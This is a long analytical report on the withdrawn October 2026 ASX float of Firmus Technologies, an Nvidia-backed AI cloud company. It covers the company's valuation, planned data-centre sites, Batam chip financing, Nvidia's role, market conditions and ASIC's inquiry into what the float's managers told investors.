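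杨 pointed out that at A$8.25 the shares would have been worth about US$23 billion, some US$7 billion less than the debt, and concluded that the stock was effectively a highly leveraged credit instrument. That reasonably describes what Firmus planned to become, but not the company that would have listed on 23 October, since a business with 46 MW running could not yet have borrowed and spent anything like US$30 billion. Buyers would have taken on the risk of that debt gradually, as Firmus drew the loans and built the sites.

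### How listed neoclouds compare

CoreWeave, the best-known listed neocloud, was a much more developed business than Firmus when it floated in March 2025. It had revenue of US$1.9 billion in the previous year and sold its shares at a valuation of about US$23 billion, 12 times that revenue. Firmus asked for a higher valuation with less than 3% of the revenue. CoreWeave also had to cut its price, from a planned range of US$47–55 a share to US$40, but it went ahead with the sale.

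By October 2026 share prices were falling across the whole group. On the day Firmus had been due to start trading, Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, had fallen by 15–20% in a week. A fall of that size would have taken Firmus shares from A$11 to between A$8.80 and A$9.35. Investors who refused to buy on 8 October could not have known about these falls, which suggest that they avoided a loss.

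Comparing other companies with Firmus's multiple of 10.5 requires each company's share price, net debt and forecast 2028 EBIT, and the forecasts must be based on the same assumption about construction. Firmus's figure is based on the company having finished everything it plans to build, while an ordinary analyst's forecast for CoreWeave allows for some delay, which lowers the EBIT and raises the multiple. Firmus could therefore look cheaper than its rivals simply because its forecast was more optimistic.

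A more direct comparison is the yield on CoreWeave's bonds, which Parekh also reported had passed 15%. Bondholders are paid before shareholders, so shareholders in Firmus, which has far less in operation, would normally want a higher return than CoreWeave's bondholders. If every site is two years late, raising the discount rate in the worked example from 12% to 15% lowers the value of a Firmus share from A$6.60 to A$5.70.

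Australian investors could compare Firmus with NextDC, a listed local data-centre company. The Bull noted that about a quarter of NextDC's sold capacity was already operating, compared with about 5% of Firmus's. NextDC mainly provides space and power for other companies' computers, so it does not have to replace a fleet of chips every few years. For that reason, a dollar of NextDC's EBIT should be worth more than a dollar of Firmus's, even if both companies build all the capacity they have sold.

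## Whether the sites could be built and paid for

Firmus had 46 MW running in October 2026 and asked investors to value it on about 911 MW. In the worked example on the share price, finishing every site two years late cut the value of a share by 40%. A buyer at A$11 therefore had to believe that Firmus could finance the other 865 MW and build it on time. *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* (Cheng, 2026) linked the withdrawal to such doubts. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of one of Australia's largest pension funds, also stayed away, but he liked the company's story and objected only to its valuation, according to *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (Dina, 2026).

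### What was running

Nearly all of Firmus's working capacity is a single 42 MW hall in Melbourne, which serves Meta. The contract for about 18,400 chips that Bloomberg reported in March, without naming the customer, is probably for this hall. The plan for Batam allows about 2.1 kW per chip (360 MW for up to 170,000 chips), and at that rate 18,400 chips would need 39 MW. If the contract is for the Melbourne hall, the customer was Meta, and the contract adds no capacity beyond the 42 MW that Firmus already counts.

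The hall is also the best evidence of how quickly Firmus can bring a large site into service. *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract*, an October 2025 notice from Infratil, an investor in CDC Data Centres, forecast that CDC would start delivering about 40 MW by April 2026. The hall was running by October 2026. A year from announcement to operation is fast, but CDC provided the building and Firmus only had to fill it.

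To finish 865 MW by the end of 2028, Firmus would have to bring about 32 MW into service every month from October 2026. In Melbourne it managed 3.5 MW a month. Builders can work on several sites at once, so the task is less difficult than this comparison suggests, but Firmus had not yet finished a large data centre of its own.

### What was planned

| Site | Planned capacity | What Firmus had in place by October 2026 | Planned completion |
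|---|---|---|---|
| Launceston area, Tasmania | 430 MW | 84 MW under construction; agreement for 104 MW of hydroelectric power | by 2028 |
| Batam, Indonesia | 360 MW | building partner; chip agreement with Nvidia | 2027–2028 |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | about 75 MW | contract with OpenAI | by 2028 |

The 75 MW figure for Kuala Lumpur is what remains of the 865 MW total after subtracting the other two figures. The Bull also lists earlier-stage sites in South Australia and Singapore. Their capacity is either included in that 75 MW or additional to the total.

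The 84 MW site, at St Leonards in Launceston, is probably the campus for 36,000 chips that Project Southgate started with in 2025. At 2.1 kilowatts each, those chips would need 76 MW.

About half of the planned capacity was outside Australia. A year earlier, Firmus had promised 1.6 GW within the country, but the Melbourne and Tasmanian sites total 0.472 GW, or 30% of that. Firmus had planned to put much of the missing capacity in buildings owned by CDC.

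### The break with CDC

CDC was supposed to be the landlord for the whole national programme, Project Southgate. w.media's *Firmus partners CDC on Southgate to scale to 1.6 GW* reported that CDC would provide the physical infrastructure, and Information Age put the programme's cost at about A$73 billion. CDC promised buildings that ran on renewable energy and used almost no water. Its founder, Greg Boorer, predicted thousands of jobs.

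A landlord such as CDC pays for the building and recovers the cost through rent, so a young company like Firmus needs cash only for the chips and the equipment around them. Without CDC, Firmus has to pay for its own buildings, as in Tasmania, or find another partner, as it did in Batam.

Firmus's partnership with CDC ended some time in 2026. In February, w.media's *Firmus secures USD 10bn Blackstone-led deal to scale AI factories* reported that the two were still working together on parts of Southgate. Boorer disclosed the break on 6 October and called the two sides "misaligned". Curtis said the decision was mutual and had been made earlier in the year.

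Both accounts can be true, since Boorer gave a reason and Curtis described how the decision came about. Neither man explained what the two sides disagreed on, which is what an investor would most want to know. A dispute over rent would have little bearing on Firmus's prospects, but if CDC had doubted that Firmus could pay for 1.6 gigawatts of space, investors would have reason to worry, because CDC was the only company that had already housed a large Firmus system.

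In Curtis's favour, the sites in the October offer did not depend on any new CDC building, so the 865 MW was as achievable on 7 October as on 5 October. But investors had now seen Firmus announce a programme costing A$73 billion and lose most of it within a year, and they could reasonably wonder how firm the new plan was. Firmus also still rents 42 of its 46 MW from CDC, the partner it had just lost, although nothing suggests that CDC wants it to leave.

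### Power and opposition in Tasmania

The Tasmanian sites have the advantage of hydroelectric power. Firmus reached an agreement for 104 MW with two state-owned companies, Aurora Energy and Hydro Tasmania. This is enough for St Leonards, which would draw about 92 MW if it reaches the power usage effectiveness of 1.1 that Firmus expects at new sites. But the agreement covers less than a quarter of the 430 MW planned for the area.

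Tasmania uses roughly 1,200 MW on average, so the remaining 430 MW of data centres would raise the state's demand by more than a third if they ran at full load. Tasmania's hydroelectric output depends on rain, and in dry years the state imports electricity from the mainland.

AAP reported in The Queenslander that two planned Tasmanian sites had faced community opposition, but did not give the reasons. Residents near data centres elsewhere commonly object to their electricity and water use, their noise, and the small number of permanent jobs they provide after construction.

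Firmus promotes the Tasmanian campus as Australia's first "sovereign" AI factory running on renewable power, where "sovereign" means that the computing would stay under Australian control. The renewable power and the company's claims of efficient cooling reasonably address concerns about emissions. They do less to address concerns about electricity bills, because hydroelectric power that goes to Firmus is not available to anyone else. Firmus would have to show that new generation will accompany the new demand.

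The opposition had not stopped the first site, where Firmus was already building. The other 346 MW look more at risk, because objectors usually have more influence before construction starts. Rob Talevski, the Webull Australia chief executive who had doubted the demand for the shares, also thought the growing backlash against data centres might make them harder to build than investors first assumed. He was speaking of the industry in general, not of any particular delay in Tasmania.

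### Whether the plan cost A$51 billion or US$51 billion

Information Age gives the total cost of the five planned data centres as "$US51 billion" in its first paragraph and "$51 billion" further down. Elsewhere the article uses a plain "$" for Australian dollars, so one of the two must be a mistake. A$51 billion is only US$35.7 billion.

The planned funding suggests that the $51 billion cost was in Australian dollars. Firmus intended to borrow about US$30 billion. With US$5 billion from the float and US$2 billion from the August investors, it would have had about US$37 billion, or A$53 billion, which is close to the stated cost. If the cost was in US dollars, Firmus would have been about US$14 billion short even if the float had succeeded.

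There are better reasons to think the figure is in US dollars. The profit forecast and contract total in Firmus's offer were in US dollars, and a writer is more likely to leave out "US" by accident than to add it. The cost of the older Southgate plan also suggests US dollars. Links in the Information Age article give that cost as A$73.3 billion, or US$51.3 billion at US$0.70 to the Australian dollar.

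That match may be a coincidence. If it is not, someone has mistakenly attached the US$51 billion cost of the old 1.6-gigawatt programme to the five sites. Southgate was to cost US$32 million per megawatt. At that rate 865 MW would cost about US$28 billion, whereas US$51 billion works out at US$59 million per megawatt. Newer chips cost more, but probably not enough to explain a rise of over 80% in a year.

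So the currency is most likely US dollars, but US$51 billion may be too high for the five sites and is best treated as an upper estimate. If the real cost was nearer US$37 billion, the float, the planned loans and the August investors' money would together have covered it, and the contracts would leave much more than the US$21.8 billion calculated earlier.

### Who pays first in Batam

The Batam project shows why a company with signed customers can still run short of cash. In June 2026 Firmus agreed to develop the campus with Nvidia and DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company. The agreement runs until 2034, and Firmus planned to install up to 170,000 Nvidia chips in 2027 and 2028, according to *狂揽130亿！英伟达投的AI基建独角兽又融资了* (茄子, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication Zhidongxi.

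Firmus expected to receive US$25–30 billion in the first six years from offtake agreements, in which customers commit to buying capacity in advance, according to The Business Times' *Australia's AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (2026). Sean reports from the audited accounts that Firmus had committed to buy US$8.3 billion of chips. If those chips are for the whole campus, customers would pay about three times the price of the chips. Their payments would also have to cover electricity, space, staff, interest and Nvidia's share of the cloud revenue, but the project looks profitable if it runs as planned.

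The difficulty is that Firmus has to pay for the chips before it receives any rent. It has to make a prepayment to secure them, which for Batam meant up to US$550 million by December 2026, and pay the rest when they arrive. Rent starts only after Firmus has installed, connected and tested the system.

A simplified example shows how much cash this takes. Suppose Firmus makes the full prepayment in December 2026 and buys the remaining US$7.75 billion of chips in four equal batches from July 2027. Each batch starts earning rent one quarter after Firmus pays for it. Full rent is US$4.6 billion a year, the middle of the expected range spread evenly over six years. The example leaves out all other costs. All amounts are in billions of US dollars.

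| Period | Paid for chips | Rent received | Cash position | Cash position if rent starts six months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| July–September 2027 | 1.94 | 0 | −2.49 | −2.49 |
| October–December 2027 | 1.94 | 0.29 | −4.14 | −4.43 |
| January–March 2028 | 1.94 | 0.57 | −5.50 | −6.36 |
| April–June 2028 | 1.94 | 0.86 | −6.58 | −8.01 |
| July–September 2028 | 0 | 1.15 | −5.44 | −7.44 |
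| October–December 2028 | 0 | 1.15 | −4.29 | −6.58 |

If the work stays on schedule, Firmus needs up to US$6.6 billion and does not recover it until late 2029. If the chips arrive on time but the halls are six months late, it needs up to US$8 billion, because even customers with take-or-pay contracts do not pay for unfinished halls.

Lenders can provide much of this money. If they advanced 80% of the price of the chips, Firmus would need only US$1.7 billion of its own for the Batam order. The prepayment is the hardest part to borrow, because in December 2026 there would be no chips for a lender to repossess if Firmus defaulted. A lender would have to rely on the customers' contracts, which would be worth little if the campus never opened.

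The US$2 billion that investors promised in August was more than three times the December prepayment, so the prepayment alone was unlikely to cause Firmus to fail, provided the August money had arrived and the company had not already spent it in Tasmania or Malaysia. The larger problem was the US$7.75 billion that Firmus still had to pay for the chips. It had planned to spend A$4.4 billion (US$3.1 billion) from the float on servers, which would have covered only 40% of that amount even if all of it had gone to Batam.

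Firmus's need for cash had also grown faster than it expected. In April it called its US$505 million share sale the last before the float, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus targets $2bn ASX IPO after locking in $505m equity*. In August, after the Batam agreement, it sold another US$2 billion in shares, about four times as much. By 茄子's figures, Firmus had raised US$1.35 billion from shareholders in the six months to April, so the August sale brought the total to US$3.35 billion, or 40% of the price of the Batam chips.

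Firmus had not yet arranged all the borrowing for its plan. The loan facility that Blackstone's funds led in February was for US$10 billion, a third of the US$30 billion that Firmus intended to borrow. Lenders had agreed to it before Firmus announced Batam and would probably want new shareholders' money in place before lending more.

### The search for money after 9 October

Within two weeks of the withdrawal, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Nvidia was discussing a private investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

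An investment of that size could cover the December prepayment and preserve the Batam order, but it could not replace the US$5 billion float. On 29 October, Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) described billions of dollars of Firmus's chip commitments as in doubt. This fits the Batam figures, since Firmus would still need to find most of the US$8.3 billion after raising an extra US$500 million, although that investment might persuade lenders to provide more.

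The talks became less certain when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the person most responsible for its investments in customers, suddenly resigned. In November, The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reported that the deals with Firmus and the neocloud Nscale depended on whether Nvidia would keep investing at the same pace without him. The Information also reported that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had tried to limit Nvidia's riskiest bets. She might still agree to invest in Firmus, whose shares might look less risky to Nvidia at a lower price.

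Firmus also had to float by 30 November or give some earlier investors bonus shares, according to Sean. It did not float, so it owed them the shares unless they had agreed to change the terms. Investors ask for such a clause because a delayed float leaves them holding shares they cannot easily sell.

Bonus shares cost the company no cash, but they reduce everyone else's stake. Suppose the investors with this right own 19% of Firmus and receive one free share for every ten they hold. Their stake rises to 20.5%, and the other shareholders' falls from 81% to 79.5%. The bonus shares also lower the average price these investors have paid. For someone who bought at A$4.50, it falls to A$4.09 a share, and a new private investor is likely to start negotiating from the lower price.

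By early December, neither Firmus nor Nvidia had announced a new investment, and the prepayments were due that month. Firmus could still draw on the August money, negotiate a later date, or take fewer chips. Postponing the order would preserve cash but delay rental income, and customers who have signed for capacity in 2027 may be entitled to leave if it is not ready.

### Nvidia as supplier and investor

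Nvidia would gain from a rescue because it sells Firmus the chips, owns shares in the company and, under the Batam agreement, receives part of the cloud revenue. In April, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reported that Nvidia had taken part in Firmus's share sale that month and that Firmus would use the money to deploy hardware based on Nvidia's forthcoming technology.

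There is a reasonable commercial case for this. Suppliers of expensive equipment often help customers pay for it, as carmakers do when they lend to buyers. Firmus has multi-year contracts with Meta and OpenAI, and its problem in Batam is that it must pay its bills before it receives rent. Nvidia can judge well whether the project will work, because it designs the systems and sees what other customers are ordering. The revenue share also gives it a reason to care how well the campus runs after the sale. Huang said in October that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts".

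The opposing view is that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If Nvidia bought US$500 million of new shares and Firmus used the money for the Batam prepayment, most of it could return to Nvidia within weeks. Nvidia would then hold more Firmus shares, and Firmus would have made the first payment on an order worth up to US$8.3 billion. Outsiders would see the order as independent demand, although Firmus could not have made that payment without Nvidia.

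Nvidia could also absorb a loss on its Firmus shares more easily than other shareholders, because it sells chips to Firmus. If it keeps 70% of the price of its chips as gross profit, an order of US$8.3 billion earns it US$5.8 billion. As long as Firmus paid for the chips, Nvidia could lose its whole US$500 million investment and still have about US$5.3 billion of that profit left. A pension fund that bought the same shares at the same price would have no chip profit to offset its loss.

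The sums are much larger across the industry. Dina, citing The Information's analysis of Nvidia's filings, reports that by July Nvidia had put more than US$170 billion at risk to support neoclouds and other large customers. Up to US$164.5 billion of this was in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than US$7 billion directly in AI cloud providers. In a downturn these risks would reinforce one another, because Nvidia would lose chip sales while its shares in customers fell in value and landlords called on its guarantees.

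The case for calling Nvidia's investment in Firmus a supplier financing its own sales is much stronger if Nvidia could not easily sell the same chips to someone else. If demand is as strong as Huang said, Nvidia does not need to finance Firmus to make the sale. The investment would then make sense mainly as a way to keep a wide range of customers, so that Nvidia does not rely on a few giant cloud companies that are designing their own chips. Nvidia's willingness to guarantee other companies' leases suggests that at least some of its customers could not expand as quickly without its help, even if their own customers want the capacity.

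It also matters where the rent ultimately comes from. Meta can pay for the Melbourne hall from its advertising profits, without relying on money from Nvidia or the companies Nvidia supports. OpenAI still loses money and depends on investors, including Nvidia, so its contract in Malaysia is less independent evidence of demand. The strength of the evidence for Batam depends on who signed the offtake agreements and whether Nvidia has guaranteed or promised to buy any of the capacity, as it has elsewhere.

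The terms of a rescue would give some indication of which view is right. In August, Nvidia invested alongside Coatue, Blackstone's funds and Jane Street, whose businesses don't depend on selling chips to Firmus. If investors like these joined a new sale on the same terms as Nvidia, it would be hard to dismiss the sale as Nvidia supporting demand for its own chips. The price would be much weaker evidence of what Firmus was worth if Nvidia bought alone, two months after the wider market had refused the shares.

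## Whether the market or the company was to blame

When Firmus withdrew the float on 9 October, its board cited recent market volatility. Critics answered that share prices were near record highs and that investors had turned down one overpriced company. A related explanation is that so many AI companies were raising money that investors could pick the ones they liked best. Share prices that week and the results of other offers help test these claims.

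### How volatility can sink a float

Volatility is the size of price swings in either direction, so a market can be volatile without falling. It matters in a float because buyers commit their money before they can sell. An investor who placed a firm order for Firmus shares on 8 October could not have sold them until 23 October, 11 trading days later. If a share typically moves by 4% a day, a move of about 13% either way is ordinary over that period (4% times the square root of 11). Buyers want a discount for taking that risk, and they want a larger one when the market is more volatile.

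Firmus was more exposed than most companies because it planned to borrow so much. With US$30 billion of debt, an 8% fall in the value of the whole business would have cut the share price by 16%, from A$11 to about A$9.25.

High interest rates also worked against the company. On 6 October the 30-year US government bond yielded about 5.65%, close to levels last seen in 2002, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Each extra percentage point of interest on US$30 billion of debt would have cost Firmus US$300 million a year, about 5% of the operating profit it projected for 2028.

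Later events make the board's decision look better. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite fell in the week to 16 October, their worst since late June. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) linked the selling to worries that higher interest rates could curb investment in AI infrastructure. CoreWeave and other neoclouds fell sharply the following week, and Firmus would have started trading at the end of that week. But investors had refused to pay A$11 before these falls.

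### What share prices did

Australian shares had been weak for some time. The S&P/ASX 200 index did not close above its 30-day average between late August and 12 October, according to The Bull's *ASX 200 Reclaims Near Term Momentum Marker* (2026). The index rose on some days, including 22 September, when technology shares led the gains. Business Standard's *Australia's ASX 200 rises as tech stocks lead gains* (2026) attributed the improved mood partly to optimism about AI.

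American technology shares were strong until the middle of the bookbuild. The Nasdaq rose 319 points on 2 October as investors came to expect no rise in interest rates that month (Dittman, 2026, *Nasdaq Adds 319 Points as Rate-Hike Odds Ebb*). It then closed at record highs on 5 and 6 October, and Nvidia's market value approached US$6 trillion.

| October | S&P/ASX 200 at close | US technology shares | The Firmus offer |
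|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 | 8,686 | Nasdaq up 1.06% to a record | Last day before the order book opens |
| Tuesday 6 | 8,736 | Nasdaq up 0.45% to a record | Order book opens |
| Wednesday 7 | 8,728 | Chip shares begin a five-day fall | Managers consider A$9 |
| Thursday 8 | about 8,661 | Nasdaq down 1.31% | Order book closes without a price |
| Friday 9 | 8,717 | Chip shares fall again | Firmus withdraws |

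The Australian index gained 0.4% over the week of the bookbuild, according to The Bull's *ASX 200 Returns Neutral on Year, As Tech Stems Selling* (2026). Its technology sector fell 1.5% over the week despite rising 2.23% on Friday, so it must have been down about 3.6% at Thursday's close, when the order book shut. Those were difficult conditions for selling technology shares, but far from a crash.

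Reuters' *Nasdaq ends down as chipmakers fall and bank earnings roll in* (2026) reported that an index of chip makers in the United States lost more than 8% in the five trading days to 13 October. The fall therefore began on Wednesday 7 October. Even then, the chip index was up more than 70% for the year, and the Nasdaq was only 1.4% below its record.

The order of events is a serious problem for the board's explanation. By Wednesday night in Sydney, the managers were already considering cutting the price to A$9. Sydney was 15 hours ahead of New York, where Wednesday's trading had not yet begun, so the last full day of American trading they had seen was Tuesday's, which ended at a record high. The Nasdaq's 1.31% fall on Thursday, 8 October came in the early hours of Friday in Sydney, after the order book had closed.

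Falling chip shares could have made it harder to find buyers at A$8.25 on Thursday, and Thursday's losses in New York could have influenced the board on Friday morning. But neither can explain why demand at A$11 was already poor on Wednesday.

A defender of Firmus could reply that the big indices were misleading, because a few giant companies can lift an index while most shares fall. Reuters counted 408 Nasdaq shares at new lows on 13 October and only 47 at new highs. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the Swiss bank UBS, had already warned that fewer shares were driving the rally. A headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops 0.5% at Close While Dow Holds Flat* (2026) listed data-centre and optical-equipment companies among the biggest fallers on 8 October. A young data-centre company probably faced a harder market than the Nasdaq's record suggests.

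But the harder market was no surprise. On 22 September, *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) described the main AI investments as holding up while smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile. On 25 September, the Reuters article *Analysis-Data center IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows* (Wang and Ngui, 2026) reported that higher interest rates threatened to reduce the opportunity for data-centre floats. The A$11 price became public on 1 October, so Firmus and its managers had time to allow for both risks.

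Shares in Maas Group, Firmus's supplier and part-owner, fell 6.65% on the Friday of the withdrawal, while Australian technology shares were rising. The Bull put the fall in Maas shares for the whole week at 32%. Investors were marking down a company connected to Firmus far more than technology shares in general.

### Too many companies raising money

Many new shares can lower prices even if investors think no worse of the industry. Suppose investors want to hold US$100 billion of AI infrastructure shares, and the shares already listed are worth that much. Companies then offer another US$25 billion of shares at current prices. If investors still want to hold no more than US$100 billion, the prices of all the shares, old and new, have to fall by 20%. In practice the fall would be smaller, because lower prices attract new buyers. A fund can also hold back from one offer because it expects a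 better one next month.

The data-centre companies Switch, Vantage Data Centers and CyrusOne were exploring or preparing floats in the autumn of 2026, according to Wang and Ngui. Data-centre companies had been expected to account for about a third of all new share issues in the rest of the year, 卜 reported for Wallstreetcn in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*, citing *The New York Times*.

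Firmus was competing with the largest AI companies for investors' money. Capital Brief expected OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to hold three of the biggest floats in history during 2026. SpaceX, which runs large AI data centres, was already trading by October. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost certainly not yet floated, because floats of that size would have ranked above Firmus in Dealogic's list of the year's largest. Funds that wanted to buy shares in either had a reason to keep cash available.

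These were some of the other sales in the second half of the year:

| Seller | Type of sale | Amount sought | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSquare, data centres | Float | up to US$1.35 billion | July | Raised US$1.05 billion after a price cut |
| Firmus | Private share sale | US$2 billion | August | Investors agreed to buy |
| SB Energy, data centres and power | Float | not announced, at a valuation of US$50–60 billion | September | Postponed to October, then paused |
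| SoftBank, technology investor | Bonds | US$10 billion | late September | Taking orders on 25 September |
| Accelevation, data-centre power | Float | US$540 million raised | 30 September | Completed |
| Firmus | Float | US$5 billion | 6–9 October | Withdrawn |
| DayOne, data centres | Float | up to US$5 billion | filed 5 October | Paused by 20 November |
| DayOne | Bank loan | HK$1.86 billion (about US$240 million) | 5 November | Completed |

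DayOne, Firmus's building partner in Batam, was the most direct competitor for investors' money. DayOne (2026) announced its public filing for a New York float late on 5 October, the morning of 6 October in Sydney, just as Firmus's order book was due to open. It wanted as much money as Firmus, but at a valuation of about US$20 billion, a third lower than Firmus's. DayOne also had more capacity in service. Firmus had 46 MW, while DayOne had 962 MW, according to 杨 (2026) in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, published by the Chinese news site DoNews.

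DayOne's revenue was US$512 million in the first half of 2026, so its proposed valuation was about 20 times its annualised revenue. Firmus sought a valuation of about 600 times its revenue. DayOne looks somewhat better in this comparison than it should, because its customers bring their own servers and it cannot earn as much per megawatt as a company that also rents out chips. DayOne also relied on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for nearly 70% of its revenue. Still, a global fund that wanted to invest in Southeast Asian data centres could skip Firmus and wait a month or so for DayOne.

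Many Australian funds may buy only Australian-listed shares, so they could not have bought DayOne or SpaceX instead, and the New York listings did not compete directly for their money. For them the difficulty was the size of the offer. Suppose a fund manages A$2 billion and may put no more than 3% of it into one company. It could spend at most A$60 million on Firmus, and would probably have to sell other Australian shares to do so. It would take almost 60 such funds, each buying its maximum, to fill the A$3.5 billion of the offer open to outsiders.

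Australia's large pension funds have far more money, but they face a different constraint, a government test that compares their returns with those of market indices every year. A large holding that does badly can therefore hurt a fund's standing as well as its members' savings. Firmus was likely to join the main indices soon after listing, which would have made a small holding fairly safe under the test but would not have protected a fund that bought much more than the index weight.

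Firmus therefore needed overseas funds, which were the buyers with the most alternatives. Some of them may have been saving money to invest in DayOne, OpenAI or Anthropic, although no fund has publicly given that as its reason for refusing Firmus.

### How similar offers fared

If similar companies had sold their shares at full price in the same weeks, the market could hardly be to blame for Firmus's failure. If they had sold only at a discount, market conditions might explain a similar discount on Firmus's shares. The board's explanation would be strongest if good and bad companies alike had failed to sell their shares.

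At least one AI-related float went well, so investors were evidently still buying new shares in the industry. Accelevation, which provides power equipment for data centres, raised US$540 million and began trading on 30 September, the day before Firmus's terms became public, according to Law360's *Kirkland-Led Data Center Infrastructure Firm Prices $540M IPO*. But its offer was about a ninth of the size of Firmus's, and an equipment supplier can earn money from the building boom without financing the buildings.

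CSquare's IPO is a rough guide to the size of discounts at the time. The company had hoped to sell 50 million shares at US$23–27 each but settled for US$21, according to The Real Deal's *Brookfield-backed CSquare's IPO missed target by $300M* (2026). That was 9% below the bottom of the range and 16% below the middle.

A 16% discount on Firmus's A$11 price gives about A$9.25, close to the first reduced price that its managers considered. They reportedly tried A$8.25 next, 25% below the original price, and Firmus still did not complete a sale. But CSquare floated in July, and investors may well have wanted larger discounts by October. CSquare's float also shows that a data-centre company could accept a disappointing price and list anyway.

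The closest match to Firmus is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank that planned to build the world's largest data centre in Ohio. OpenAI was to rent the whole site, and SB Energy expected US$439 billion from the lease over about 20 years from 2028. SB Energy had no data centre running and wanted a valuation of more than US$50 billion. According to 卜, its banks could not find enough buyers in its price range, even after OpenAI's finance chief joined a call to reassure investors.

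SB Energy postponed its float in the week of 22 September, two weeks before the Nasdaq's record. Investors were therefore refusing to pay a high price for an unbuilt data centre while American technology shares were still rising. This is the best evidence that Firmus's problem was its type of business, although SB Energy also had to answer questions from the US securities regulator. Wang and Ngui quoted Ke Yan of Shenton Research, an investment research firm in Singapore, who said investors were separating demand that was "contracted and already energised" from demand that was only planned. About 95% of the capacity Firmus had sold was only planned.

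Established operators also had trouble listing, contrary to Yan's rule. AirTrunk, a large Australian data-centre operator backed by Blackstone, was one of three companies that paused or withdrew listings in the week to 15 October, along with Firmus and SB Energy, according to a market blog post by Mark (2026), *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*. DayOne, with its 962 MW, had paused its listing by 20 November because investors doubted that high valuations in the industry would last, according to 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划*. It could still list in 2027 and was considering a smaller offer.

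These later failures support the view that the market had turned against data-centre companies in general, but only for the period from mid-October. They don't show what investors would have paid for shares in a less ambitious Firmus offering on 7 October. Firmus's failure may also have contributed to the later ones, since fund managers who have just seen one large data-centre float collapse will look harder at the next.

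DayOne's pause also weakens the claim that too many companies were selling shares at once. By November, Firmus, SB Energy and AirTrunk were no longer competing for investors' money. If a shortage of money had been the main problem, DayOne should have found it easier to sell its shares. Falling prices may have outweighed that benefit, but doubts about valuations explain the pause more directly.

### A warning for AI, or one overpriced company

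Several reports treated the withdrawal as a sign of wider trouble. Information Age wrote of "waning investor interest" in the AI building boom. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, went further a few days later, likening some of the money flowing into the sector to "casino gambling". He was not talking about Firmus, but his company sells AI chips, so he had little to gain from discouraging investors.

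The Bull mainly blamed the pricing, and concluded that the failure had exposed a gap between what private investors and the public market would pay. Rob Talevski's opinion that a cheaper float could succeed fits this explanation. On this view, other AI companies had little to fear if they set sensible prices.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. If investors had lost faith in AI as a whole, they would hardly have pushed Nvidia towards a value of US$6 trillion in the same week. SpaceX shares rose 7.6% after hours on 5 October, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 closes at 7,787 as Nasdaq leads broad market higher* (2026). That added about US$99 billion to SpaceX's value, more than three times the valuation Firmus sought. But if the problem had been Firmus alone, SB Energy would probably have found buyers in September.

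Murdoch and Chen took a position between the two, calling the weak demand a warning that investors "remain selective about AI issuers" even during the boom. That view best fits September and early October, when investors still wanted companies already earning money from AI but were much less willing to pay in advance for data centres that did not yet exist.

That reluctance also raises the cost of borrowing. A US$18 billion loan for a data centre Oracle was developing in New Mexico had reportedly fallen to 89–91 cents on the dollar, partly because of local opposition to the project. If such a loan pays 9% interest and has five years left, someone who buys it at 90 cents earns about 11.75% a year, since the borrower still has to repay the full dollar. That buyer will want a similar return from the next developer. Paying 11.75% instead of 9% on US$30 billion would cost Firmus an extra US$825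 million a year, about 14% of its projected operating profit.

Developers who cannot raise money cheaply can ask their suppliers for help, but that help is limited. Nvidia first planned to support SB Energy's Ohio project with up to US$250 billion, according to 卜, but cut that to US$105 billion after its own investors questioned the risk.

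## What the bankers told investors, and the regulator's inquiry

In the first days of October, the managers of the Firmus float told investors that orders exceeded the shares on sale. Within a week they were considering a lower price because too few investors would pay A$11. Early orders do not bind the funds that place them, so an offer can look full and then fail even if nobody lied. But managers who exaggerate demand may break the law, and in late October the regulator, ASIC, confirmed that it was looking into what the managers had said.

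### What investors heard

On Monday 5 October, the day before the order book opened, Ngui's Reuters article *Australia’s Firmus to allocate half of up to $5.5 billion IPO* reported the managers' claim that "indications of interest" had exceeded the shares available. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the sale. The Bull also called the bids indicative, but treated them as evidence of deep demand from Australian and overseas institutions.

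Morgans, the Australian broker among the four managers, told clients by email that the offer was oversubscribed, according to *Corporate watchdog to probe failed $44b Firmus float* (2026), an AAP report in The Queenslander. Information Age quoted a stronger claim, that demand was "well in excess of the offer size", from an *Australian Financial Review* column of 8 October about bankers' emails. Both claims may come from the same email, although Information Age attributed the second to the float's underwriters and brokers in general.

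These messages mattered more because Firmus had not yet lodged its prospectus. It planned to do so on 12 October, four days after the order book closed. Australian law allows companies to take orders from professional investors before lodging a prospectus, so institutions had to rely on draft documents, meetings and what the managers told them.

ASIC's *Allocations in equity raising transactions* (2018), a review of how Australian banks and brokers run share sales, found that most institutional investors want to know whether an offer is "covered", meaning that the managers have enough usable bids to sell every share. If it is, other investors evidently want the shares, and the managers will not have leftover shares to sell after the listing. Other institutions told ASIC that they ignore messages about coverage and judge each offer for themselves.

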